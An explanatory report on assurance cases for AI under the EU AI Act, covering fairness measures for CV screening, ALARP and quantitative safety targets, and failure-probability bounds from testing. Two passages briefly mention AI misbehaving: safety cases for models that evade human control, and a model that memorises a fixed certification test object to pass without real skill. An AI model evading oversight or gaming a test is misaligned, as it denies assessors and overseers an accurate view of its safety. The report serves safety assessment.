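The researchers tried their list on software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks, working with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries in their results describe finished work, such as tests with simulated attacks. Others are instructions, such as to describe the dataset. The dataset entry gives limited coverage of rare timing attacks as an example of a weakness to record, but the list does not connect this weakness to the separate entries on the detection rate and the simulated attacks. In an assurance case, the weakness would count as a doubt about the claim that the software detects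 attacks. That claim would stay unsupported until the engineers either showed that their tests covered timing attacks or narrowed the claim to exclude them.

A list helps someone writing an argument avoid leaving out a requirement such as record-keeping, and two authorities can compare systems more easily if both use the same 66 activities. A provider could therefore use the list to check that its assurance case covers every article, and use the case to explain why the results are good enough.

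### One argument for machinery law and AI law

A manufacturer of an AI safety component has to satisfy machinery law as well as the AI Act. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, IASEAI conference, 2026) examines whether one argument could show compliance with both laws ("homologation" means official approval). It combines the Machinery Regulation's requirements for technical documentation with the AI Act's requirements for documentation, risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale.

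They compare these requirements with what they call an "efficient assurance argument", which an assessor can judge with limited resources and without retesting the whole system. Such an argument needs measurable claims, models and assumptions that the assessor can understand, and a rigorous chain of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. It also needs a development process organised around the argument, with tools and methods that the company can reuse.

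The paper finds a large overlap. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires the maker of a data-driven safety control to describe its capabilities and limitations, and the AI Act requires similar information. A well-written assurance case already states both in its claims and assumptions. The risk management that Article 9 requires would produce much of the evidence for the case.

The paper contains no worked case, and no notified body tried the method. The paper therefore makes it plausible that one document could meet the requirements of both laws, but does not show that an assessor would accept the document or finish sooner. It assumes that both laws apply directly to machinery, as they would have before the 2026 amendment. Its comparison should still help manufacturers with the AI requirements due to be added to machinery law.

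Locherer and colleagues also warn about fixed tests. Assessors may check a conventional sensor by seeing whether it detects a standard object, such as a black cylinder, but a learned model could memorise the cylinder and pass without being good at detecting people. The researchers suggest that certification bodies compile representative test data that the manufacturer has not seen.

### Claims for a CV-screening system

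Software that ranks job applicants can hardly injure anyone, but an assurance case can have a top-level claim about fairness. The guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, ICO's *Annexe 5*, lists fairness beside safety among the possible goals. Suppose a company sells software that reads nurses' CVs for Portuguese hospitals and recommends applicants for interview. A recruiter makes the decision. The company's top-level claim might be that recruiters who use the software overlook few qualified applicants, and do so no more often in one protected group than in another. It could support this with the following claims, whose figures are illustrative:

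| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data (Article 10) | The test data contain at least 3,000 qualified applicants from each group compared, and hospitals of every size | Breakdown of the data by group, hospital and career path | Future applicants resemble past ones |
| Appropriate accuracy, without discrimination (Articles 10 and 15) | The software rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants, and the rates for any two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points | Comparison with the verdicts of experienced nurses who read the same CVs without names | The nurses recognise a qualified applicant |
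| Effective oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters correct at least 80% of the software's wrong recommendations | A trial in which recruiters review 200 CVs, some with deliberately wrong recommendations | Recruiters have as much time per CV at work as in the trial |

The claim about oversight would be false in a hospital whose recruiters open only the recommended CVs. They could still turn down a weak applicant the software recommended, but they would never find a good one it rejected. The company would have to require, as a condition of use, that recruiters also read a sample of the rejected CVs.

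The number of applicants matters because chance alone produces differences between groups. If the test data contained only 500 qualified women and 300 qualified men, and the software rejected 10% of each, the measured difference would have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 percentage points either way. Even a measured difference of zero would then leave room for a true difference above the 3-point limit. With 3,000 people in each group, the margin falls to 1.5 points. The company will rarely find that many people in a small group. If only 20 of the qualified applicants use a wheelchair, one more rejection raises their rate by 5 points, so the company should leave the claim unsupported for this group and tell its customers.

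The company also has to know which group people belong to, which can mean using sensitive data about ethnic origin, religion or health. Article 4a of the AI Act now sets the conditions for this. DLA Piper explains that the use must be strictly necessary, so the company may not use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would do. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amended rule also covers deployers, so a hospital could use such data to check its own recruitment for bias under the same test.

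The evidence goes out of date when the company retrains the model. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) presents software that collects test results from the standard descriptions of a model and its data, and links them to the fairness claims they support. The CV company could use it to compare the groups again for every new version. People would still have to decide whether the company had compared the right groups, because the software could not check this.

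### Choosing a measure of fairness

In *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Hauer, Adler and Zweig propose a procedure for choosing fairness measures and limits, using a job application system as their example. They borrow it from acceptance test-driven development, in which the people who commission, build and test software agree on examples of how it should behave before anyone writes it. For fairness, they would add to this group lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and members of all the groups that might suffer discrimination.

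This panel collects situations that people might consider unfair. It looks for a measure that would detect each one, records any that no measure detects, and sets limits for the chosen measures. The developers turn the limits into automatic tests. The assurance case documents why the panel considered these tests sufficient. It also includes claims that could later become false, such as the claim that nobody has published a new fairness measure that the panel should consider.

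One reason to set more than one limit is that the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If 90% of qualified applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and the software wrongly rejects 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, the overall rate is 7%. In a test with equal numbers from both groups, it would be 15%. Hauer and colleagues suggest that a panel might set separate limits for realistic and balanced data.

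They also suggest swapping the gender in real applications and checking whether the result changes. This would show whether the software reacts directly to a name or title, but it could miss indirect discrimination. For example, the software might mark down applicants for gaps in employment when more women than men have taken parental leave.

In their example, the system should be fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. This is a poor top-level claim for the AI Act because an applicant who never learns why she was turned down is unlikely to sue, so a company could discriminate for years with little legal risk.

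The harder problem is that reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose that the nurses on the CV company's panel consider 500 of 1,000 women qualified and 300 of 1,000 men, and that the software makes mistakes at the same rate for both:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 450 of 500 | 270 of 300 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 50 of 500 | 70 of 700 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |
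| All applicants recommended | 50% | 34% |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 90% | 79% |

The software is fair if fairness means that qualified men and women have the same chance of reaching the interview, but not if it means that men and women overall reach it equally often, or that a recommendation is equally reliable for both. To recommend as many men as women, it would have to add 160 men, at least 130 of them unqualified, or drop 160 women, at least 110 of them qualified. More accurate software would reduce the differences in reliability, but even perfect software would recommend more women as long as the proportion of qualified applicants differs between men and women.

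An assurance case cannot resolve this conflict, but it can make the company state which measure it chose and why, so that a critic can object. The critic might first question the panel's verdicts, because if the nurses underrated men's CVs, equal error rates would reproduce their prejudice.

### Fairness, cost and the people affected

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template, abbreviated to PRAISE, for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable. It defines acceptable use as use that no affected person could reasonably reject. The argument has sub-claims that the system benefits people, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict their autonomy. People using the template record who receives each benefit and who bears each risk or restriction, then argue that the distribution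 is fair. Transparency supports all these claims, since nobody can judge them without information.

The CV software saves the hospital time and earns the provider money. Applicants with ordinary careers may hear back sooner, but an applicant who trained abroad may face a higher risk of wrongful rejection and gain nothing. PRAISE rules this out because no group should bear only risk. Groups that gain very little should receive compensation or more benefit. The provider could change the model, or the hospital could have a person read every CV with foreign qualifications. PRAISE also requires a check that the system does not entrench existing inequality, so a hospital that employs few foreign-trained nurses could not treat its past hiring as the standard.

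The template does not set limits. Porter and colleagues consider it an open question how to measure non-physical harms such as discrimination, and whether there are thresholds for tolerating them.

Safety engineers often accept a remaining risk when reducing it further would cost far more than it gained. This reasoning is harder to apply to discrimination. EU equality law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if they are a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but saving money alone does not justify them. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear how the Act balances innovation against fundamental rights.

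The CV company still needs a limit, since two groups will almost never have identical error rates. It should not justify its 3-point limit by what reaching 2 would cost, but it could argue that its tests cannot reliably detect smaller differences, that it investigates any larger one, and that it found no equally accurate version of the software that treats the groups more alike. An assessor can check each of these three claims, although a judge might still find the remaining difference unlawful.

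Article 27 of the Act requires only specified deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes. They include public bodies, such as a public hospital that uses software to rank job applicants, but usually not a private company that uses similar software to hire drivers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) objects that the assessment concentrates on the risk of harm and so deals with rights only indirectly. For example, the hospital might record that some applicants could lose an interview but not consider whether the ranking violates their right to equal treatment.

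PRAISE and the method of Hauer and colleagues both depend on the people affected by a system taking part. In the Scania example, one item on the list was whether affected users and communities had taken part in design and testing. According to the entry, security experts and engineers reviewed the design. That may be adequate for detecting cyberattacks but would not be for screening CVs. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues name limited engagement with stakeholders as one of the main obstacles to fair AI.

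Job applicants are especially hard to involve because they have no organisation of their own, and staff representatives speak for people who already have jobs. PRAISE allows trusted representatives to take part in their place, so the CV company could pay an association of foreign-trained nurses to look for objections. Since the company would assess its own system, nobody else would have to approve its choice of representatives.

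### The BIG Argument

A CV-screening company may argue well about fairness but use a model that does not meet its own requirements. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to connect such levels. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Safety is balanced against other values, technical claims are integrated with social ones, and the whole rests on established safety practice. The overall case has four kinds of modules:

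| Module | What its author argues | Example for the CV software |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, following PRAISE | Benefits, risks and restrictions are fairly distributed | Foreign-trained nurses do not bear only risk |
| System | The system is safe enough within and outside its intended conditions | The software refuses to rank CVs for other professions |
| Purpose-specific model, following AMLAS | The trained model meets the requirements that come from the system | Error rates differ by at most 3 points |
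| General-purpose model | The model has no dangerous capability, or controls reduce the risk | The language model cannot help users carry out a serious cyberattack |

A medical example shows how the levels connect. Software had learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and sudden changes of dose can harm them. On the same patient cases, it recommended a large change 35% of the time, whereas clinicians made one 3% of the time. The developers told the model how far each recommended dose departed from the previous one, and added a penalty to the function that training minimises:

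λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows with any excess, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases. The developers had thus traced a clinical danger to a term in the training mathematics. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the model module cannot establish whether that is acceptable. The system module would have to show, for instance, that a doctor reviews every large change, and the ethics module that the benefit to patients justifies the remaining risk.

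The general-purpose module matters if the CV company builds its product on another supplier's large language model. Safety cases for such models mostly concern severe misuse, such as help with weapons, and models that evade human control. A supplier can argue about these dangers without knowing what its customers will build, but its argument gives almost no support to a claim about nurses' CVs. Habli and colleagues therefore allow a link between the two model modules but still require an argument for the specific purpose. The CV company would have to run its own tests of the language model on CVs and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model. If the supplier changed it without notice, the claims about error rates would describe a model that the hospitals no longer used.

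BIG leaves conflicts between fairness measures to the people who build the ethics module. Habli and colleagues illustrate their modules with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, but they do not apply the whole argument to any one product. They call for case studies of actual AI systems.

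## Two tests of whether an AI component is safe enough

AMLAS and the BIG Argument help a manufacturer organise its claims, but both leave it to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, put that decision at the top of the argument. Their structure, which they first proposed in 2021, supports the claim that a learned component is sufficiently safe with two further claims:

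- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP claim).
- The component meets a quantitative safety target, which is a maximum acceptable probability of a dangerous failure (the target claim).

Each claim makes a "risk acceptance criterion" explicit. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk acceptance criteria* page defines such criteria as the terms of reference for assessing whether a specific risk is acceptable. The researchers suspected that earlier argument patterns had failed to connect test results with safety because they left the criterion unstated or mixed several. For instance, an engineer might report that the tests activated 90% of a neural network's neurons. Nobody can tell whether 90% is enough, because no evidence links such figures to a level of safety.

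### A robot that reads gestures

The researchers' example is a factory robot that judges, as a forklift driver would, whether a person has noticed it and is letting it go first. The dangerous failure is a false go-ahead, in which the component reports a signal that nobody gave. A worker who waves to a colleague might then find the robot driving at her. If the component overlooks a real signal, the robot only waits a few seconds longer than necessary. The target therefore covers the false go-ahead:

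*Within its target application scope, the component falsely detects a right-of-way signal in at most one of N cases.*

The **target application scope** is the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work and for which its test results hold, such as certain types of hall, lighting and work clothing. The proposal does not set a value for N, because the right value depends on what the function does and where customers use it.

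The manufacturer also has to define what counts as a "case". Suppose the robot has 200 encounters a day with people who give no signal. If N is 20,000 encounters, the target allows one false go-ahead every 100 days. If N is 20,000 camera images and each encounter produces 50 images, the target could allow one every two days.

### Why doing everything practicable is not enough

**ALARP** stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, cite an English court judgment of 1949 as the authority for this test. In simplified form, a company may leave out a safety measure only if

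cost of the measure / value of the harm it would prevent > g

where g is greater than 1. Some regulators expect a higher g for more serious risks. Suppose a second camera costs €4,000 and would prevent injuries valued at €1,000 over the robot's life. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the camera. ALARP would also let the manufacturer leave it out if g were 3, but not if g were 10.

ALARP suits AI because the technology changes quickly. A fixed list of safety measures would soon be out of date, but ALARP requires more as better measures become affordable.

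However, ALARP only requires makers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the remaining risk may still be more than the people exposed to it can tolerate. The researchers illustrate this with software that recognises traffic signs. On a 2019 benchmark, a state-of-the-art recogniser might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. Models have improved since then, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A car using this software that passed ten stop signs a day could misread one about every three weeks. It would be too dangerous for the road even if its developers had done everything reasonably practicable.

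Safety engineers therefore apply ALARP only between two limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, it is too small to need further reduction. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) matches these zones to the AI Act's classes. Banned practices correspond to the intolerable zone, high-risk systems to the ALARP zone and minimal-risk systems to the acceptable zone. The comparison explains the design of the Act, but it can't replace a limit for a particular product. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a gesture reader that fails once in ten encounters belongs to the same class as one that fails once in a million.

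### Three ways to set the target

The proposal considers three criteria that could provide a fixed limit:

| Criterion | What the new system must achieve | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | It adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | The permitted failure rate may be too low for a learned model |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good" | It is at least as safe as comparable existing technical systems | Often no comparable technical system exists |
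| Positive risk balance (PRB) | It causes less harm than the present arrangement, including the people in it | Someone has to measure how often people make mistakes |

The researchers associate most existing functional safety standards with MEM. The European railway standard EN 50126 gives a well-known version of the calculation. It starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, which it puts at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A technical system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

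For the robot, suppose that a worker meets it 20 times a shift without giving a signal, over 220 shifts a year, and that one false go-ahead in 1,000 kills someone. The permitted probability p of a false go-ahead follows from

20 × 220 × p × 0.001 ≤ 10⁻⁵,

so p can be at most about one in 440,000. Even the lowest typical error rate that Adler and Klaes gave for classification models in 2022 is about 440 times as high. A manufacturer could relax the target by making a false go-ahead less deadly, for example by limiting the robot's speed near people.

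GAMAB requires no such calculations when a good comparison exists, as it might when a new train replaces an old one. But manufacturers mostly use AI for functions that earlier technology could not provide. A conventional robot that stops for everyone never misreads a gesture, so the new robot could not match it on gesture errors. Comparing the two robots' total risk would be fairer, but the robot that always stops might still have the lower risk.

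PRB instead compares the robot with a forklift and its driver. The idea comes from automated driving. According to the technical report ISO/TR 4804, automated vehicles are expected to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. If forklift drivers misread a worker's intention once in 20,000 encounters, the robot would have to misread it less often than that, which is a far easier target than one in 440,000. The researchers assume a PRB target for their example because it can allow a useful product that MEM would rule out.

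But few factories know how often their drivers misread people. They record injuries, but not the times a driver misjudges a gesture and brakes in time. An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. The robot might cause fewer accidents overall but still endanger workers who gesture differently because of a disability. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns that even a low risk may be unfair if workers or vulnerable users bear all of it. A manufacturer that uses PRB should therefore also compare the robot with human drivers for each group that might be at greater risk.

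### What each phase of development contributes

Before anyone argues about the model itself, Adler and Klaes want the manufacturer to show that conventional software could hardly do the same job. The manufacturer must then reduce the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for instance with plausibility checks. The robot might accept a go-ahead only if a laser scanner also shows that the person has stopped walking. The argument divides into the ALARP claim and the target claim only after these steps.

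Five phases of the component's life supply the support for the two claims:

| Phase | ALARP claim | Target claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Engineers define the task, the target application scope and the target, which guide all later work |
| Construction | Yes | No | Developers train the model and can make it safer, but they are not yet testing it soundly |
| Analysis | Yes | No | Developers look for weaknesses in order to improve the model |
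| Testing | No | Yes | Testers measure the finished model but don't improve it |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | The company collects data for improvements and checks that the robot still works within its scope |

Developers alternate between construction and analysis. Suppose they discover that the model mistakes workers who shield their eyes from the sun for workers giving way. They add recordings of this movement, retrain the model and repeat the analysis. After several rounds, they have indirectly adapted the model to the recordings they use for analysis, so a good result on these may overstate how well the model performs on new recordings. The result is evidence that the developers worked to reduce errors, but it cannot support the target claim.

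For the target claim, testers need previously unused recordings that represent the target application scope. Training data may contain far more eye-shielding than occurs in a real hall, because the model has to learn from it, but the same excess would distort a test of how often the model fails. The proposal therefore treats the data for training, analysis and testing separately, rather than in one "data" phase as AMLAS does.

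Since the testers see only a sample of all possible encounters, the target claim also needs a confidence level. The manufacturer might require the probability of wrongly confirming the target to be below 0.0001. It can choose a stricter confidence level for a more dangerous function without changing N.

In operation, the component should detect when it is unreliable, such as in poor lighting, so that the robot can slow down. This supports the ALARP claim. The company must also notice if a customer uses the robot outside its scope. For example, if the factory starts sending the robot into an open yard, the test results from the hall no longer support the target claim.

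The researchers use phases because no one has a complete list of the weaknesses of machine learning, and an argument that deals with every item on an incomplete list proves little. A list of phases can be complete, since everything developers do to a model happens at some point in its life. But the developers could still overlook an important measure within a phase, such as recording workers wearing gloves.

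### When to stop improving the model

Developers can rarely say in advance how much of a measure is enough. It would make little sense for a standard to prescribe a type of neural network or a minimum number of training rounds for every application. Under the proposal, developers instead track what each measure achieves and continue until the improvement levels off. For example, developers testing random training settings continue as long as the model keeps improving to a reasonable degree.

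The decision depends on a ratio that the researchers call alpha (α), the reduction in uncertainty about dangerous failures relative to the effort spent. Suppose that each new batch of training recordings costs €10,000 and has the following effect:

| Batches added | False go-aheads per 100,000 encounters | Reduction from the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | 24 | 11 |
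| 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 |

If the manufacturer thinks €10,000 is worth spending only for a reduction of at least 2, it can stop after the fourth batch. It should first check that the last reduction was not small by chance, since one more or one fewer error in the analysis data could change the decision.

A more serious limitation is that the rule covers only the measures a developer has tried. The figures show that more recordings of this kind no longer help much, but not whether a different measure, such as a camera that also measures distance, would help. A developer could reach a plateau quickly by trying only cheap measures. To support the ALARP claim, the manufacturer therefore has to show which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

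The researchers say the acceptable ratio also depends on the business case. A company with thin profits might argue that fewer safety measures are practicable for it than for a richer competitor, even though its robot could injure a worker just as badly. The target claim limits how far the company can take this argument.

### When one test demands more than the other

In the example, the manufacturer has reached 20 false go-aheads per 100,000 encounters, or one in 5,000. If the PRB target is one in 20,000, the component satisfies ALARP, but its error rate is four times the target. The manufacturer must then spend more than is reasonably practicable or give up the product in this form. It could also restrict the target application scope to well-lit halls where workers have learned one unmistakable hand signal, if the component meets the target there.

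An estimated rate of exactly one in 20,000 would not be enough, because the true rate could be higher. The manufacturer would have to invest more, in a better component or more testing, to show with the required confidence that the true rate is below the target.

ALARP can also be the more demanding test. Suppose that another component has met its target by showing a rate below one in 50,000, and that a €200 lamp would halve the errors in a dark corner of the hall. Under ALARP, the manufacturer still has to provide the lamp. Without the ALARP claim, the manufacturer could leave it out because the component has already met its target.

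The researchers ask whether anyone should pursue a product that needs more investment than is reasonably practicable, but they consider this separate from safety. A company might still pursue such a product if it expects to spread the cost over many robots.

### Article 9 and the meaning of "acceptable"

The AI Act also combines a duty to reduce risk with a test of the risk that remains. Article 9 sets out both, and the legislators changed the wording considerably between 2021 and 2024:

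| Text | How far to reduce risk through design and development | Test for the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act | "as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| ALARP | Until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains | None, unless engineers add a limit |

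Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the 2021 wording because it seemed to prevent cost from being considered. The wording closely followed European law on medical devices, where the Commission had already rejected "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk management standard ISO 14971, which had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. ISO and the Commission later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

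The result was confusion about when a manufacturer could stop adding safeguards. An industry group of notified bodies reported this uncertainty, and some consultants advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. A developer can always add another safeguard, so any company that sells a product must have stopped at some point. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule nobody can follow to the letter encourages companies to hide their real reasons for stopping.

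They preferred Parliament's approach and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise. ALARP favours caution because it requires gross disproportion, and a company has to state the costs and benefits it weighs. They acknowledged the main objection, that commercial providers have an interest in settling every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. A strict phrase such as "as far as possible" may at least discourage this.

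The final Act kept "technically feasible" from Parliament's text but dropped "reasonably" from the judgement of the remaining risk. It also left out Parliament's reference to involving experts and external stakeholders. It adopted the Council's limit on the scope of Article 9, which covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, published after the 2026 amendment, contains the same wording.

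Teichmann reads ALARP into this text, which would let a provider stop reducing a risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. On this reading, the words "appropriate" and "state of the art" elsewhere in the Act support the same conclusion. This reading is plausible, since the Act also calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. But a measure can be technically feasible without being worth its cost. The €4,000 camera is clearly feasible, even if its cost is grossly disproportionate. The word "reasonably" determines which risks Article 9 covers, and it does not clearly excuse a provider from taking a feasible measure against a covered risk.

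Until a court settles the matter, a provider takes a legal risk if its assurance case claims only that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It would be safer for the provider to list the feasible measures it rejected and, where it can, give reasons other than cost. For instance, a second camera might delay the robot's reaction, or a stricter threshold for accepting gestures might make the robot stop so often that workers switch the function off. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give a similar example from medicine, where lowering the power of an electrosurgical device would reduce the risk but could leave the device too weak to work.

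The target claim fits Article 9 more easily, because the one-in-N limit can be one of the probabilistic thresholds that the provider must define before testing. Paragraph 5 requires acceptable risk for each hazard and for the system overall, so a single target is not enough. The robot may also drop its load or fail to see a person. If the manufacturer allows a total of 10⁻⁵ deaths per worker per year, the false go-ahead can account for only part of that total.

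The Act does not explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in any official document, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. *Acceptable Misalignment* adds that probability alone is not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because frequent failures may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, while a rare catastrophe may not be.

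Article 9 also doesn't specify who judges whether a system is safe enough. Under internal control, the provider does, and it has an interest in being lenient. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and that engineers verify that the system meets it. The paper cites aviation, where critical functions such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The European Transport Safety Council also wants authorities to set acceptable safety levels for automated vehicles, and it objected to draft EU rules that let manufacturers define their own. As with standards, these levels would be easier to set for a single kind of product than for everything the AI Act covers.

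It is also uncertain whether the legal standard will become stricter over time. Teichmann expects the acceptable remaining risk to shrink as the state of the art improves. But CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice, which need not be the safest method available. Good practice can also get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention that Google announced in early 2023 that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. A fixed target would protect people against such a change, provided the companies had not set it themselves.

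### Attacks on the argument

The researchers list two ways to attack an assurance case with this structure. A critic of the ALARP claim could object that engineers do not yet know enough about which measures work for AI, or which combinations work best, so the manufacturer may have done everything it considered practicable and still missed something simple. A critic of the target claim could object that there is too little practical experience and data to justify the target, whether it comes from MEM or PRB.

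They reply to both that the manufacturer should collect data in operation and monitor the market. A **safety performance indicator** measures whether a claim or assumption in the assurance case is still true in use. For the robot, it could be the number of times a person steps back or presses the stop button just after the component reports a go-ahead. Over time, such data would show which measures reduce failures, and committees could use the data to write better standards.

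How quickly this happens depends on the number of robots. If ten robots each have 200 encounters a day with people who give no signal, and the true rate is one in 20,000, a false go-ahead will occur about every ten days. A manufacturer with a large fleet could discover within weeks that its target was wrong, if its indicator detects these events. But the manufacturer can collect this data only after the sale, and meanwhile the first workers to share a hall with the robot bear the risk. The reply is more convincing if the first robots drive slowly enough that a false go-ahead is unlikely to injure anyone.

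## How tests and monitoring become a failure probability

A manufacturer that has chosen a quantitative safety target must show that its component meets it. Most published argument patterns use test results for this and cover monitoring, data quality and use in the wrong conditions only qualitatively. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* combines all of these in one calculation, using the example of a component that detects stop signs in a car's camera images.

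IEC 61508 does not apply its failure probabilities to software, but they make sense for a learned component because nobody knows in advance which inputs it will receive. If a recogniser always misses stop signs half covered by a branch, its failure probability depends on how often cars meet such signs, and testers can estimate that from a sample.

### The stop-sign calculation

A dangerous failure occurs when an image shows a stop sign but the component reports none and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002 per image with a stop sign. The test must show this at a confidence level of 99.99%, so a component with a higher failure probability has at most one chance in 10,000 of passing. A failure does not necessarily make the car run the stop sign, since the car may also use a map or further images.

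The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CL | Confidence level | 0.9999 |
| p | Upper confidence bound on the probability of missing a stop sign within the target application scope | Comes from the test |
| q | Probability that the car meets a stop sign outside that scope | 0.0005 |
| d | Lower confidence bound on the share of misses within the scope that the component flags as doubtful | 0.30 |
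| r | Share of uses outside the scope that the component detects | 0.495 |
| e | Probability that a test image has the wrong label | 0.001 |

Suppose nobody uses the recogniser outside its scope, which is public streets in Germany. Testers show it 100,000 representative images of stop signs on those streets. A recogniser with a true miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200, but could miss fewer by luck. To rule out luck at the required confidence, the testers must observe fewer than 149 misses. The measured rate therefore has to be below about 0.0015 to support a claim of 0.002.

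In reality, some drivers will cross into France, and the authorities may redesign the sign. Testers cannot collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so the researchers assume the worst, which is that the recogniser misses every stop sign there. The failure probability is then at most p(1 − q) + q. With q at 0.0005, p may be no higher than

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

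The component can recover some of this margin by flagging doubtful answers while the car is driving. After a warning, the car can slow down, prompt the driver to take over or switch to a simpler algorithm that has been proven safe. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. Because 200 is a small sample, the testers can claim only that it flags at least 30% of misses at the required confidence.

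The combined bound follows from looking at each place where the car can meet a stop sign. With probability q it is outside the scope, where every answer counts as a failure. With probability 1 − q it is inside, where the recogniser misses the sign with a probability of at most p and leaves at most a share 1 − d of the misses unflagged. Together, this gives

failure probability ≤ p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q.

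Setting the right-hand side to 0.002 gives a permitted p of about 0.0021. The paper gives the bound as p(1 − q − d) + q, which is lower than the right-hand side used here by p·q·d. In the example, this difference is about 0.0000003, which is negligible.

A location check helps with use outside the scope. The researchers assume that half of such use happens abroad and that satellite positioning detects 99% of it, so r is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The last term of the bound shrinks from q to q(1 − r), and the permitted p rises to about 0.0025. The table also converts each bound into a number of misses, which the paper does only for testing alone:

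| Evidence in the calculation | Highest permitted p | Misses permitted in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Use outside the scope added | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| Runtime detection added | 0.0021 | about 160 |
| Location check added | 0.0025 | about 190 |

The monitor and the location check thus allow a recogniser with 170 misses to pass, although it would have failed on test results alone. The recogniser used to measure d in the example would still fail, because with 200 misses in 100,000 images its upper bound would be about 0.0026, which is too high even in the last row.

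The confidence level also needs a correction. The bounds on p and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 0.02%. The combined result therefore holds with at least 99.98% confidence, but not necessarily 99.99%. The testers can fix this by calculating both bounds at 99.995%, which would lower the permitted number of misses in the testing-only case by only two or three.

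### How many test cases a target needs

The smallest possible test is one without any failures. If a component fails with probability p, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be no higher than 1 − CL, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − CL) / ln(1 − p).

Mechanical and electrical engineers have long used such tests, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies them to software that sorts cases into two classes. For small p, the test needs roughly 3/p cases at 95% confidence and 9.2/p at 99.99%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same factors for the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatal accident.

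| Failure probability to be shown | Cases without failure at 95% | Cases without failure at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 1,500 | about 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 | about 92,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 921,000 |

Showing that the factory robot that reads gestures meets a target of one false go-ahead in 20,000 encounters would require about 184,000 encounters with no false go-aheads. A robot with 200 suitable encounters a day would need two and a half years to reach that number, and retraining the model in that time would put the earlier results in doubt.

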